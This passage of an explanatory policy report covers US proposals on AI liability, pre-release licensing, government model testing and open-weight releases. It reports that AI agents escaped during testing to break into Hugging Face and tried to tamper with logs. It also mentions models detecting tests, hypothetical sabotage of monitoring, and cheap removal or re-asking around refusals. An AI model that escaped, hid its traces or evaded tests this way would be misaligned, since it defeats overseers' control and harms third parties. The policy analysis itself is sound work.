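3. Submit statements of compliance, and from 2026 hire an outside auditor every year.

The shutdown requirement applied only to copies under the developer's control. The bill also protected whistleblowers and included plans for a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

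Under SB 1047, only the state attorney general could have sued a developer for breaking the safety rules. The penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for later ones. For a model with $100 million in computing costs, those maximums would be $10 million and $30 million. The bill gave victims no new right to sue, although people often describe it as a liability bill. Victims would have had to rely on ordinary negligence law, perhaps using the developer's violation of its safety protocol as evidence.

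Wiener weakened the bill considerably on 15 August, partly in response to suggestions from Anthropic. He removed a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and the threat of perjury charges for false statements. The attorney general could now seek penalties only if harm had occurred or was imminent. Developers had to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. Critics said even this required developers to be too confident about what strangers might do with a model. Supporters replied that negligence law already required everyone to take reasonable care.

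The supporters included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, who feared the catastrophes the bill described. Elon Musk backed it despite owning an AI company. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs, but that he was not certain. At least 113 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in favour, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA wrote its own.

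OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that Congress should deal with such risks. Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and trade associations also opposed it. The AI researcher Andrew Ng wanted the state to regulate harmful uses, such as fake pornography, rather than the underlying technology. Others worried about the effect on start-ups or expected companies to stop releasing open-weight models. Nine Democratic members of Congress from California, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed the bill, which a fellow Democrat had introduced.

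Both sides produced polls. In late August a think tank that favours regulation found that about 70 percent of Californians supported safety tests and liability for catastrophic harm. The California Chamber of Commerce found 28 percent support, after telling respondents that small start-ups might pay tens of millions of dollars for disobeying "state bureaucrats". The Chamber's question was badly slanted, and the think tank's mentioned none of the costs.

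The state Senate had passed an early version by 32 votes to 1 in May. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the changes the next day by 30 to 9. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Legislators did not try to override the veto, which would have required two-thirds of all members, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. Supporters would have needed six more votes in the Assembly than the bill had received.

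Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it selected models by cost and computation, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. He wrote that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security. He was right that computation is a poor measure of danger, but a bill that also covered smaller models would have burdened the start-ups that many opponents wanted to protect. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so the threshold was probably not the decisive problem. SB 53 requires disclosure but omits the vetoed bill's general duty to take reasonable care against catastrophe.

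### Proposals in Congress

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025). The bill would classify AI systems as products, settling the dispute over whether software counts as one, and would create a federal right to sue over them. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Hawley asked why parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car but not an AI company.

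The bill covers both developers and deployers, the businesses that put a system to use, and includes a section on unfair contract terms that limit liability. Claims could rest on a dangerous design or a missing warning, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, quotes a clause that makes developers liable for "failure to exercise reasonable care". A victim suing under that clause would have to prove much the same things as in a negligence case.

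Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had proposed nearly the opposite that June. Her RISE Act would shield developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed how they trained and specified their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025).

Proposals multiplied after the Hugging Face breach. In mid-September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care for AI companies, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). At the "Rogue AI" hearing two weeks later, Hawley described his own position as "if you break it, you pay for it."

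Taken literally, that is strict liability, but the bill he was promoting with Chris Murphy, the AI Agent Accountability Act, is narrower. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to make operators liable for knowingly running agents that recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Both could face civil claims and criminal charges. Roll Call described the standard for developers as "reckless design", which is harder to prove than a lack of reasonable safeguards because recklessness normally means ignoring a known risk. Under either version, the supplier in the example would have to prove more than that the developer's agent caused damage.

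Paul Ohm, the law professor at that hearing, wanted Congress to go further for the worst harms. He thought state negligence law, state product law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices could already apply to some AI companies. But he expected years of confusing court decisions, and he doubted criminal laws written for people who intend to hack would work for software. He proposed strict liability when agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. LaCasse reports that he also suggested letting consumers sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when an agent carries out a cyberattack. The supplier would need something like the second proposal because nobody was hurt and a wholesaler's price list is not critical infrastructure.

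Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research group LawAI had made a similar case in a statement on Chuck Schumer's Senate website. Arnold wanted developers and some deployers to be strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Congress had already imposed strict liability for releasing hazardous chemicals into the environment. Part of the argument is that a terrorist who misuses a model is unlikely to be able to compensate the victims.

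*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan published a draft CLAIM Act in October to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The SAFE AI Act draft, released around the start of December, is broader than Hawley and Murphy's bill, which covers only hacking. Hashim and colleagues write that the draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which describes the break-in at the supplier almost exactly. A victim would not have to prove intent. If the clause also does not require proof of carelessness, it would go further than Ohm's proposal, which covers only severe harms.

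In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs promised civil penalties for violations of the draft's safety rules. These penalties differ from liability because the money normally goes to the government rather than to the victim.

### The economic case for liability

The sponsors of the AI LEAD Act argue that without liability, "society is left to pay the costs of companies' decisions", in the words of a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. Economists argue more generally that a company will take too many risks if others bear the losses, because it weighs the costs and benefits to itself.

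If a developer delays a release by a month to run more tests, it might lose $30 million in sales. The tests might reduce the chance of a $10 billion accident from 1.5 percent to 1 percent, which would lower the expected harm by $50 million. The delay would then be worth it for society, but the developer will choose it only if it expects to pay for the accident. Liability gives the developer a reason to find out which tests work, so legislators don't need to know.

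Negligence and strict liability treat the risk that remains after the tests differently. If a court would consider the tests sufficient care, a developer liable only for negligence would pay nothing for the remaining 1 percent chance of an accident. Under strict liability it would face an expected cost of $100 million, so it would also have to consider whether the model was worth releasing. This is the main economic argument for strict liability. The main argument against it is that a developer collects only part of the value its model creates. If it has to pay for all the harm, it may hold back a model that would have done more good than damage.

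### Firms too small to pay

Liability gives a company little reason to prevent a loss larger than it could ever pay. For a company that can lose no more than it is worth:

expected payment = probability of the disaster × the harm or the company's worth, whichever is smaller.

A firm worth $2 billion might have a model with a 1 percent chance of causing $50 billion in harm. The expected loss to society is $500 million, but the firm can pay at most $2 billion, so its own expected payment is $20 million. It would therefore expect to save money by refusing to spend $30 million on a precaution that removed the danger entirely. Strict liability does not help, because it only removes the need to prove fault, and the firm would still lack the money to pay for the harm.

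The largest developers could pay a $50 billion judgment, but a larger disaster could do more harm than they could pay for. US transport officials value preventing one death at roughly $13 million. At that rate, a pandemic that killed two million people would do $26 trillion in harm, more than any company is worth. Nobody could sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

One solution is compulsory insurance, which American nuclear plants already carry. An insurer that covered the full $50 billion and judged the risk correctly would charge the firm at least $500 million. The firm could lower the premium by making its model safer, or give up a project that wasn't worth the risk. But insurers usually base premiums on past claims, and there have been no AI catastrophes. A single insurer would also struggle to cover $50 billion. The nuclear industry relies on a shared pool and a legal cap on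 liability, so operators still don't bear losses above the cap.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages, on top of compensation, for smaller AI accidents that could easily have been much worse. In the example, the firm's expected payment is $480 million too low. If there were also a 30 percent chance of a near miss, a punitive award of $1.6 billion after each one would make up the difference, since 30 percent of $1.6 billion is $480 million. The firm could just about afford it. However, the US Supreme Court has said that punitive awards should rarely reach ten times the compensation, which would usually limit the award for the $3 million break-in at the supplier to about $27 million.

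Personal liability would put executives' own money or freedom at risk. Murphy said that executives whose products cause damage might go to prison, according to 葉. Bankruptcy doesn't protect anyone from prison, so the threat of it could influence a small firm's managers when a damages claim would not. But it is hard to prove that one executive was responsible for what a model did, and executives who fear prosecution may prefer not to hear about bad test results. Personal liability would also do little to compensate victims.

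None of these solutions works well for a disaster on the scale of a pandemic. Liability looks much more promising for harms like the break-in, where the losses are large enough to justify a lawsuit but the developer could still afford to pay for them.

### Causation, modified models and small developers

Even under strict liability, a victim has to show who caused the harm. One company may train a model, another build an agent with it, and a third give that agent access to the internet. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) raises the difficulty of dividing responsibility among such companies, including for harm during testing. The evidence may also be poor. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to interfere with logs, and the developer holds most of the remaining records. It would be even harder to prove that a terrorist needed a model's advice to build a weapon.

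Courts have handled cases with several possible culprits before. They can hold each one liable for the full amount and leave them to divide it among themselves. A legislature could also require courts to presume that a developer's model caused the harm if the developer failed to keep proper logs. This presumption would be fairer to victims, though a developer might sometimes pay for harm it did not cause.

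A developer may have even less control after somebody modifies its model. If a customer removes the safeguards, it seems unfair to hold the original developer liable for everything that follows. But if removing them is cheap, the developer could have expected it. Under SB 1047, anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model took on the developer's duties. This threshold was easy to apply but crude, since a harmful modification can cost far less.

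Small developers object that, unlike the largest companies, they cannot afford insurance or long lawsuits. Exempting them from strict liability would protect competition, but they are also the firms least able to pay for a disaster. A better compromise might limit strict liability to a few severe harms and leave small developers under ordinary negligence law for the rest.

Some large developers accept liability in principle. OpenAI's 2026 blueprint for federal law called for liability for severe harms, with no blanket protection from lawsuits. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that the blueprint stated this principle in a single sentence, which someone still had to turn into a workable standard.

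*The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from ARI, an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, considers combining ordinary lawsuits with two alternatives. One is immunity for developers that accept audits and disclosure, which resembles Lummis's bill. The other is a fund that pays victims without proof of fault, as the United States does for some vaccine injuries. A fund could pay victims in months instead of years. But if every developer contributed the same amount, a careless one would save money at the others' expense, so contributions would have to rise with each developer's risk, which someone would have to measure.

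## Licensing and government approval before release

Liability law mostly operates after somebody has suffered harm, and no company could pay for the largest disasters. Licensing is meant to stop a dangerous model before it does damage. Under a licensing rule, a developer needs government permission to train or release a covered model. The United States has no such law for AI models. But in June 2026 OpenAI limited the launch of a new model at the government's request and released it widely only after officials agreed. Some observers therefore think the country already has licensing in practice.

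### What makes a rule a licence

People often use "licensing" for weaker rules too. The clearest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if officials do nothing.

| Rule | What the developer must do | If officials do nothing | American example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Put itself and its model on an official list | It can release | Part of the Blumenthal–Hawley framework of 2023 |
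| Notification | Tell the government its plans or test results | It can release | Biden's Order 14110 |
| Testing access | Let officials examine the model for a set time | It can release when the time is up | Trump's Order 14409, on a voluntary basis |
| Power to block or recall | Obey an order if one comes | It can release and keep selling | Emergency orders in the July FRONTIER Act |
| Licence | Apply and wait for permission | It cannot release | Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act |

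An overworked agency will let dangerous models through if it has to act to block a release, and will delay safe ones if every release needs a license. A compromise is to allow release after a fixed period unless the regulator objects. American drug companies start human trials under a similar rule, with a 30-day wait.

### A licence step by step

Suppose a company wants to release a model that is very good at finding flaws in software.

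A licensing law must first define which models need a licence. Legislators know how to write a threshold based on computation or spending, but both are poor measures of danger. A threshold based on capabilities tracks danger better but is easy to define too narrowly. The benchmark in the White House's Order 14409 covers only cyber capabilities, so it would miss a model that could help design a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking. Developers also change their models often. Requiring a new licence for every change would be unworkable, but if no change required one, a company could get approval for a harmless version and then make it more capable. Nobody has established how much a model can change before its earlier test results stop being reliable.

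The company would then file its evidence, including test results, a plan for monitoring customers' use and an account of how it protects the weights. Leading developers already write such documents, so a statute could list them today. Industry groups object to handing over more information. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice said even mandatory audits and data sharing could put trade secrets at risk. Confidential filing would address much of this concern, as it does for drug makers' manufacturing methods.

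A licensing system needs someone to check the company's tests or run new ones. The company knows its model best but has an incentive not to find faults. Government testers can use classified knowledge, for example about nuclear weapons, that the company's staff may not be allowed to see. Private assessors might be quicker to hire. Naming a tester in a statute is easy, but the tester will still need competent staff.

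The standard of proof is much harder to write. Imagine that the law required a chance of less than one in a million, per task, that the model breaks into a computer without permission. To be 95 percent confident of this, testers would need enough clean tests that a model failing once in a million tasks would have only a 5 percent chance of passing by luck:

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^n = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3,000,000.

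Three million short automated tests might be feasible in a month. But a model that only just failed this standard would still cause about 100 break-ins a day if it handled 100 million tasks daily. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. Users constantly find new uses, however, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. A number in the statute would therefore imply more precision than the evidence supports. Congress could instead forbid "unreasonable" risk and let the regulator define it, which would be more honest but would give officials a great deal of discretion.

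Attaching conditions to an approval is easier. The regulator might let the company sell to vetted security firms first, require it to monitor for misuse, or make it disable some hacking functions for ordinary customers. Developers have already used all of these measures.

A company that is refused approval needs written reasons and a way to appeal. American courts normally ask whether an agency's decision was arbitrary, and they tend to defer to the agency on technical questions. A lawsuit could easily outlast the model's commercial life, so a fast internal appeal with a deadline would probably help the company more than the right to sue.

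A regulator may want to revoke a licence when new evidence appears. This is practical if the model runs on the company's own computers, because the company can switch it off, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded.

### From Altman's proposal to the MONITOR Act

In May 2023, Sam Altman asked senators to create an agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He wanted lighter treatment for small companies and open-source projects.

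Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and colleagues justified the idea more fully that July in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The contributors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They argued that frontier models are hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of deployed models, and models spread quickly, all of which are reasons to act early. The paper recommended safety standards, registration and reporting, and some way to enforce compliance. It treated licensing as one possible enforcement method and discussed the danger that licensing would favour established companies.

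Blumenthal and Hawley's framework of September 2023 went further by proposing an independent body to license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To keep a licence, a developer would have to test models before deployment, manage risks and report incidents. The body's staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules. The framework did not set a required level of safety for models.

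By May 2025 Altman was telling the Senate that prior approval would be disastrous. That September, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill would prohibit any deployment of a covered model, including open-source release, unless the developer complied, and violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The department's testers would try to defeat the model's safeguards and would use independent and blind evaluations where feasible.

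The bill required developers to take part in the programme but not to pass it, so it fell short of a licence. A company could give the department everything it asked for, receive an alarming risk report and still release the model. The bill also told the department to propose a permanent system to Congress, so licensing might have followed.

Mark Warner's bill of 2026 would have created an AI Safety Board with access to new models 45 days before release. Ted Cruz objected on 29 September, which stopped the Senate from passing it by unanimous consent. Access alone is a testing requirement, and it becomes a licence only if the board can refuse release. Cruz did not necessarily oppose every power to stop a release. He had been negotiating another bill with Amy Klobuchar, and Stan reported in mid-September that the Senate negotiators' draft included a power to block unsafe models and an override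 of state laws. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported on the day of the objection that their talks were at a standstill. Cruz said that he was frustrated and that a markup would have to wait until after the election.

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. The government would rely on independent verification organisations for the assessments. The July FRONTIER Act would license the auditors rather than the models, as *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) shows. The draft SAFE AI Act has government evaluators do the testing, sets binding standards and lets the Commerce Secretary block a release.

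In September, ahead of his bill, Schiff (2026) praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* and said legislation was necessary to make every company accept them. But his bill has no Republican sponsor, and it would need the signature of a president who has formally disclaimed licensing.

### The testing that the Trump administration arranged

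The administration's position changed in spring 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Until then, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), officials had spent months dismissing national security worries about AI and had mostly dealt with AI by trying to override state safety laws.

Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked parts of it. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) cites reports that his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives had called him before the postponement. The draft gave the government 90 days with a model, but some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Order 14409, which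 Trump signed on 2 June, set the period at 30 days.

The order sets out a process in three stages:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model still under development counts as a "covered frontier model", and the National Security Agency decides.
2. The government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who use the model early to strengthen their defences.

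The order sets no limit on how long the partners' stage lasts, so Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* warns that the delay before a public release can exceed 30 days in practice.

Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in that section of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Victoria Espinel, who heads a trade association of software companies, welcomed the voluntary approach, according to TechTarget. But the clause applies only to that section and does not limit the government's other legal powers, one of which officials soon used.

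On 12 June the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and the public lost access to both. Export controls can cut off users in the United States because giving controlled technology to a foreign national there may count as an export. A company that cannot check every user's nationality may have to withdraw the product from everyone. Six days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked the department what legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria it had used (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026).

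OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public, but at the government's request it began on 26 June with a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company was working with officials towards a general release. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events amount to licensing. In early August the administration reportedly finished the detailed framework for voluntary reviews but did not publish it.

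The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank critical of Trump, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It has no direct evidence that the Commerce Department was punishing Anthropic for refusing a review. But OpenAI had just seen a rival's products disappear from the market, so it had little choice when it agreed to a request two weeks later. The GPT-5.6 launch looks like a case of government approval in practice. It is unclear whether a company could refuse without consequences, since none is publicly known to have tried.

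A company in this position also lacks most of what a licensing statute would give it. The standard is secret, the final decision has no deadline, and officials need not publish reasons. Suing would also be difficult, because the export control statute exempts the department's decisions from the usual court review of agency action. The five Democratic senators who wrote to the administration in August also asked which officials decide on releases and whether outside experts could take part (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's approach. Even for a company that dislikes the bill, a published licensing rule therefore has some attractions compared with the treatment OpenAI and Anthropic received in June.

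### Aircraft, drugs and nuclear plants

Supporters of licensing often point out that nobody may sell a new drug, fly passengers in a new type of aircraft or build a nuclear plant without permission. In each case, as with frontier models, the maker knows far more than the public, a mistake can kill many people, and compensation afterwards is a poor substitute for prevention.

The best-known success of government review before release is the thalidomide case. In 1960 a company applied to sell the sedative in the United States, where a drug could then go on sale after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. Frances Kelsey, the official in charge, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. Meanwhile, thousands of children in other countries were born with severe defects because their mothers had taken the drug. Keeping it off the US market had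 depended on one reviewer's persistence, so in 1962 Congress changed the law to require that companies get approval before selling a drug and show that it worked.

The comparison with drug approval is weaker on evidence. A drug trial tests a fixed molecule for a stated disease by comparing patients who take it with patients who don't. A frontier model has no single use, and it becomes more capable when a customer connects it to new tools. People also work hard to make models misbehave, whereas few patients try to defeat a drug's safety features.

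Aircraft engineers work to a standard under which a failure that would destroy the aircraft should happen at most about once in a billion flight hours. They can't test for that long, so they calculate the risk from the known failure rates of parts and the number of backups. A language model has no separate parts with known failure rates, so nobody can calculate its risk the same way.

Nuclear licensing is a closer analogy in one respect, because a company needs permission before it builds a plant, not just before it sells electricity. If a model can be dangerous during development, a licence to sell it comes too late. But nuclear regulators rely on decades of physics and operating experience, and a regulator of frontier models would start with much less. The analogy therefore supports giving a regulator the power to refuse approval more strongly than it supports any particular standard for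 granting it.

### Who gains from a licence

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, partly because it keeps competitors out. Economists call this regulatory capture. Licensing could keep out smaller AI developers through its cost. If an application cost $20 million, it would take 0.1 percent of the yearly revenue of a developer that earns $20 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $40 million. Capture can also happen later, when officials come to depend on the companies they supervise for information or jobs.

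Critics had good reason to be suspicious of AI licensing. According to CSIS, OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models when it led the field. Microsoft, its main investor, proposed licensing both the models and the data centres used to train them, and it owned many such data centres. In June 2023 *Time* reported that OpenAI had also lobbied European officials to keep general-purpose systems like its own out of the strictest category of the EU's AI Act. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused OpenAI's Sam Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. Meta had its own interest in opposing licensing, since a licensing agency might have stopped it from giving away model weights. IBM, another established company, opposed licensing from the start.

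OpenAI's record doesn't fit very well with the claim that leading AI companies sought licensing for their own advantage. If licences mainly benefited the leaders, OpenAI should have kept asking for them. But Altman turned against prior approval while his company was still a leader, and OpenAI's president helped fund a super PAC that favours light regulation. The company may have asked for licensing in 2023 because it believed in it, or because asking carried little risk when no bill existed. Its reversal coincided with a change of US president, which suggests that it was adapting to Washington.

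By autumn 2026 the more plausible danger was that large companies would shape a weak law. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported that OpenAI was the most supportive of the bipartisan Senate Commerce talks while negotiators were considering both a power to block models and an override of state laws. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that the bill might make keeping a dangerous model off the market legally harder than it already was. A company can gain as much from a lenient licence as from an expensive one, because government approval reassures customers and perhaps juries.

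Legislators can partly reduce both risks. They can exempt companies that spend less than, say, $1 billion on AI, although a challenger would then face the full cost of licensing just as it caught up with the leaders. They can bar officials from going straight from government to a job at a developer, as the 2023 framework implied. Letting the industry do some of the regulator's work needs particular care. American aviation officials let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

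### Competence, delay and abuse of power

Officials can find serious faults in a model without being able to build one. In 2025 OpenAI reported that testers at the government's testing centre had discovered two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Staffing could still limit this work, because the centre spent much of 2026 without a permanent head and developers pay far better than agencies. Government testing is most credible in areas such as hacking and weapons, where agencies have their own expertise, and least credible on loss of control, for which nobody has a reliable test.

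Delaying a model's release also delays its benefits. While a regulator examines a model that finds software flaws, hospitals and water utilities can't use it, and attackers may already have a comparable tool. Drug regulation may have caused similar losses. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the law passed after thalidomide had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, though critics replied that the decline had begun earlier and that many of the missing drugs would have been useless. Officials have a reason to be slow because the public blames them when a product they approved causes a disaster but rarely notices the benefits lost when they delay a useful product.

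More funding and deadlines can help speed up reviews. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that funded more reviewers, and the FDA accepted target dates for its decisions. Typical review times fell by about half. The fees also made the agency financially dependent on the industry, so reducing delays this way can increase the risk of regulatory capture. AI developers could shorten the wait further by giving testers early versions during training. A 45-day review that begins only when the model is finished would take up half of a three-month release cycle, while one that overlaps with development might add a week or two.

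Officials might also misuse the power to approve models. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving early access to the Republican National Committee but not the Democratic one, or delaying one company's model while a favoured competitor releases its own. It also fears secret demands about what models may say. The Defense Department's long legal fight with Anthropic makes these worries more plausible. The think tank would still let a president restrict a model temporarily, but would require disclosure and court review, and perhaps let Congress override the restriction. Those protections would work best with a narrow standard of approval, because a judge cannot easily detect favouritism when the law requires officials only to prevent "unreasonable" risk.

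### A model that never leaves the company

A developer might train a model to do AI research and decide not to sell it. Thousands of copies would write code, run experiments and help train a successor. Even without customers, the copies could sabotage the company's monitoring software or break into outside computers, and a thief could steal the weights.

A licensing requirement for release doesn't cover a developer that only uses its model internally, because that developer never seeks to release it. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the MONITOR Act's approval requirement has this gap. Order 14409's 30-day period is counted back from when a developer shares a model with partners, so it doesn't apply if the model is never shared. The 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill bars developers that do not comply with its testing programme from deploying a model in interstate or foreign commerce, which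 most naturally means supplying it to others. The bill's separate duty to take part in testing might still apply to internal use. The July FRONTIER Act would require large developers to report catastrophic risks from internal use but would not make them wait for permission.

The SAFE AI Act draft deals with the problem most directly, because government evaluators inside the company would test models before both internal and external deployment. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once. The idea has support beyond AI safety groups. In a September letter to Senate leaders, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies called for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally" (ARI, 2026).

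The start of internal deployment is hard to define because engineers try out unfinished versions of a model throughout training. Requiring approval each time would stop development. A better trigger might be when a company allows more than a certain number of copies of the model to change its main code or start training runs. Nobody knows the right number, but granting that access would leave records that an inspector could check. Without evaluators on site, the government would depend on those records, whistleblowers and unusual use of computing power to discover that the model existed.

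Even this trigger might have missed the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI was still testing the agents when they escaped. A rule on testing would be more useful in that case. Congress could require companies to test hacking agents only on networks with no route to the internet, with staff on duty who can shut the machines down. Agents might still escape occasionally, but developers could follow the rule without waiting for permission, and legislators would not have to decide first how safe a model must be.

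## Release of open-weight models

Revoking a licence achieves little once a developer has published a model's weights. American officials have debated since 2023 whether developers should be free to publish weights. The most capable open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, which Congress cannot regulate directly.

### What a developer releases

A model consists of its weights and some code for running them. The developer also has the code and data it used for training. For most leading American models, the developer keeps all of this private, and customers pay to send requests to the company's computers. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) distinguishes open-weight models, whose developers release the weights, from fully open-source ones, whose developers also release the code and training data. Most models that people call "open" are only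 open-weight.

| | Paid access | Open-weight | Fully open source |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders get | Answers | Weights, usually with code to run them | Weights, code and training data |
| Can they run it privately? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can they retrain it? | Only as the developer allows | Yes | Yes, and study what it learned from |
| Can the developer withdraw it? | Yes | No | No |

An open-weight model's licence sets the legal terms for using it. The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released its GLM-5.3 model under the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That licence lets anyone use, change or sell the model with almost no conditions. Meta's licence for Llama 2 was stricter and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Such terms restrain large companies, but criminals can ignore them.

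### No recall, and removable safeguards

Open-weight releases are contested partly because nobody can recall them. A developer can ask hosting sites to take the file down, but existing copies keep working and their owners can pass them on.

Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards. A company that sells access usually trains its model to refuse harmful requests, screens requests and answers with separate software, and bans abusive customers. The screening and bans run on the company's own computers, so they don't apply to a downloaded model. The downloaded model is still trained to refuse, but anyone with the weights can train it further on examples of compliance until it stops refusing. For GLM-5.3, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) put the cost of this retraining at a few thousand dollars of computing.

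When Britain's AI Security Institute tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused hacking tasks, but the testers got around this simply by asking again, according to the institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

People also trick closed models into misbehaving. But a company that runs a model on its own computers can fix it after learning of the trick, and can cut off the customer responsible.

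### Marginal risk, step by step

An open model that explains how to pick a lock adds little danger if the same explanation is on the internet. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore proposed judging these models by their marginal risk, meaning the harm they add beyond what people could already do with closed models or older technology. The analysis has six steps:

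1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate the existing risk without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add, given that risk and those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition, perhaps with the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Suppose criminals break into 200 hospitals a year with the tools they have. A new open model would raise that to 260, but hospitals would prevent 40 of the break-ins by using the model to find their own security flaws first. The marginal risk is the net increase over the current 200, which is 20 break-ins a year.

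Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. In their own preliminary analysis, they found that open models had already made it much easier to produce fake sexual images of real people, and that defences looked weak. They judged the marginal risk to be low for finding software flaws.

The assessed risk of a new open model depends heavily on what it is compared with. If officials compare each open model only with the previous one, every release may look harmless while the total danger grows. Comparing it with the best closed model can also mislead. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes reserving the most intensive evaluation for open models that exceed the closed frontier. But an open model somewhat behind that frontier can still be the most capable one that a criminal can use without safeguards, so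 it seems more useful to compare new open models with what is already available without safeguards.

### A cyber case: GLM-5.3

Moderately skilled criminal groups that wanted to break into companies already had automated tools for finding flaws, and from June 2026 they also had GLM-5.2, Z.ai's previous open model. Selected companies had been using Anthropic's closed Mythos Preview model for defence since April and had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

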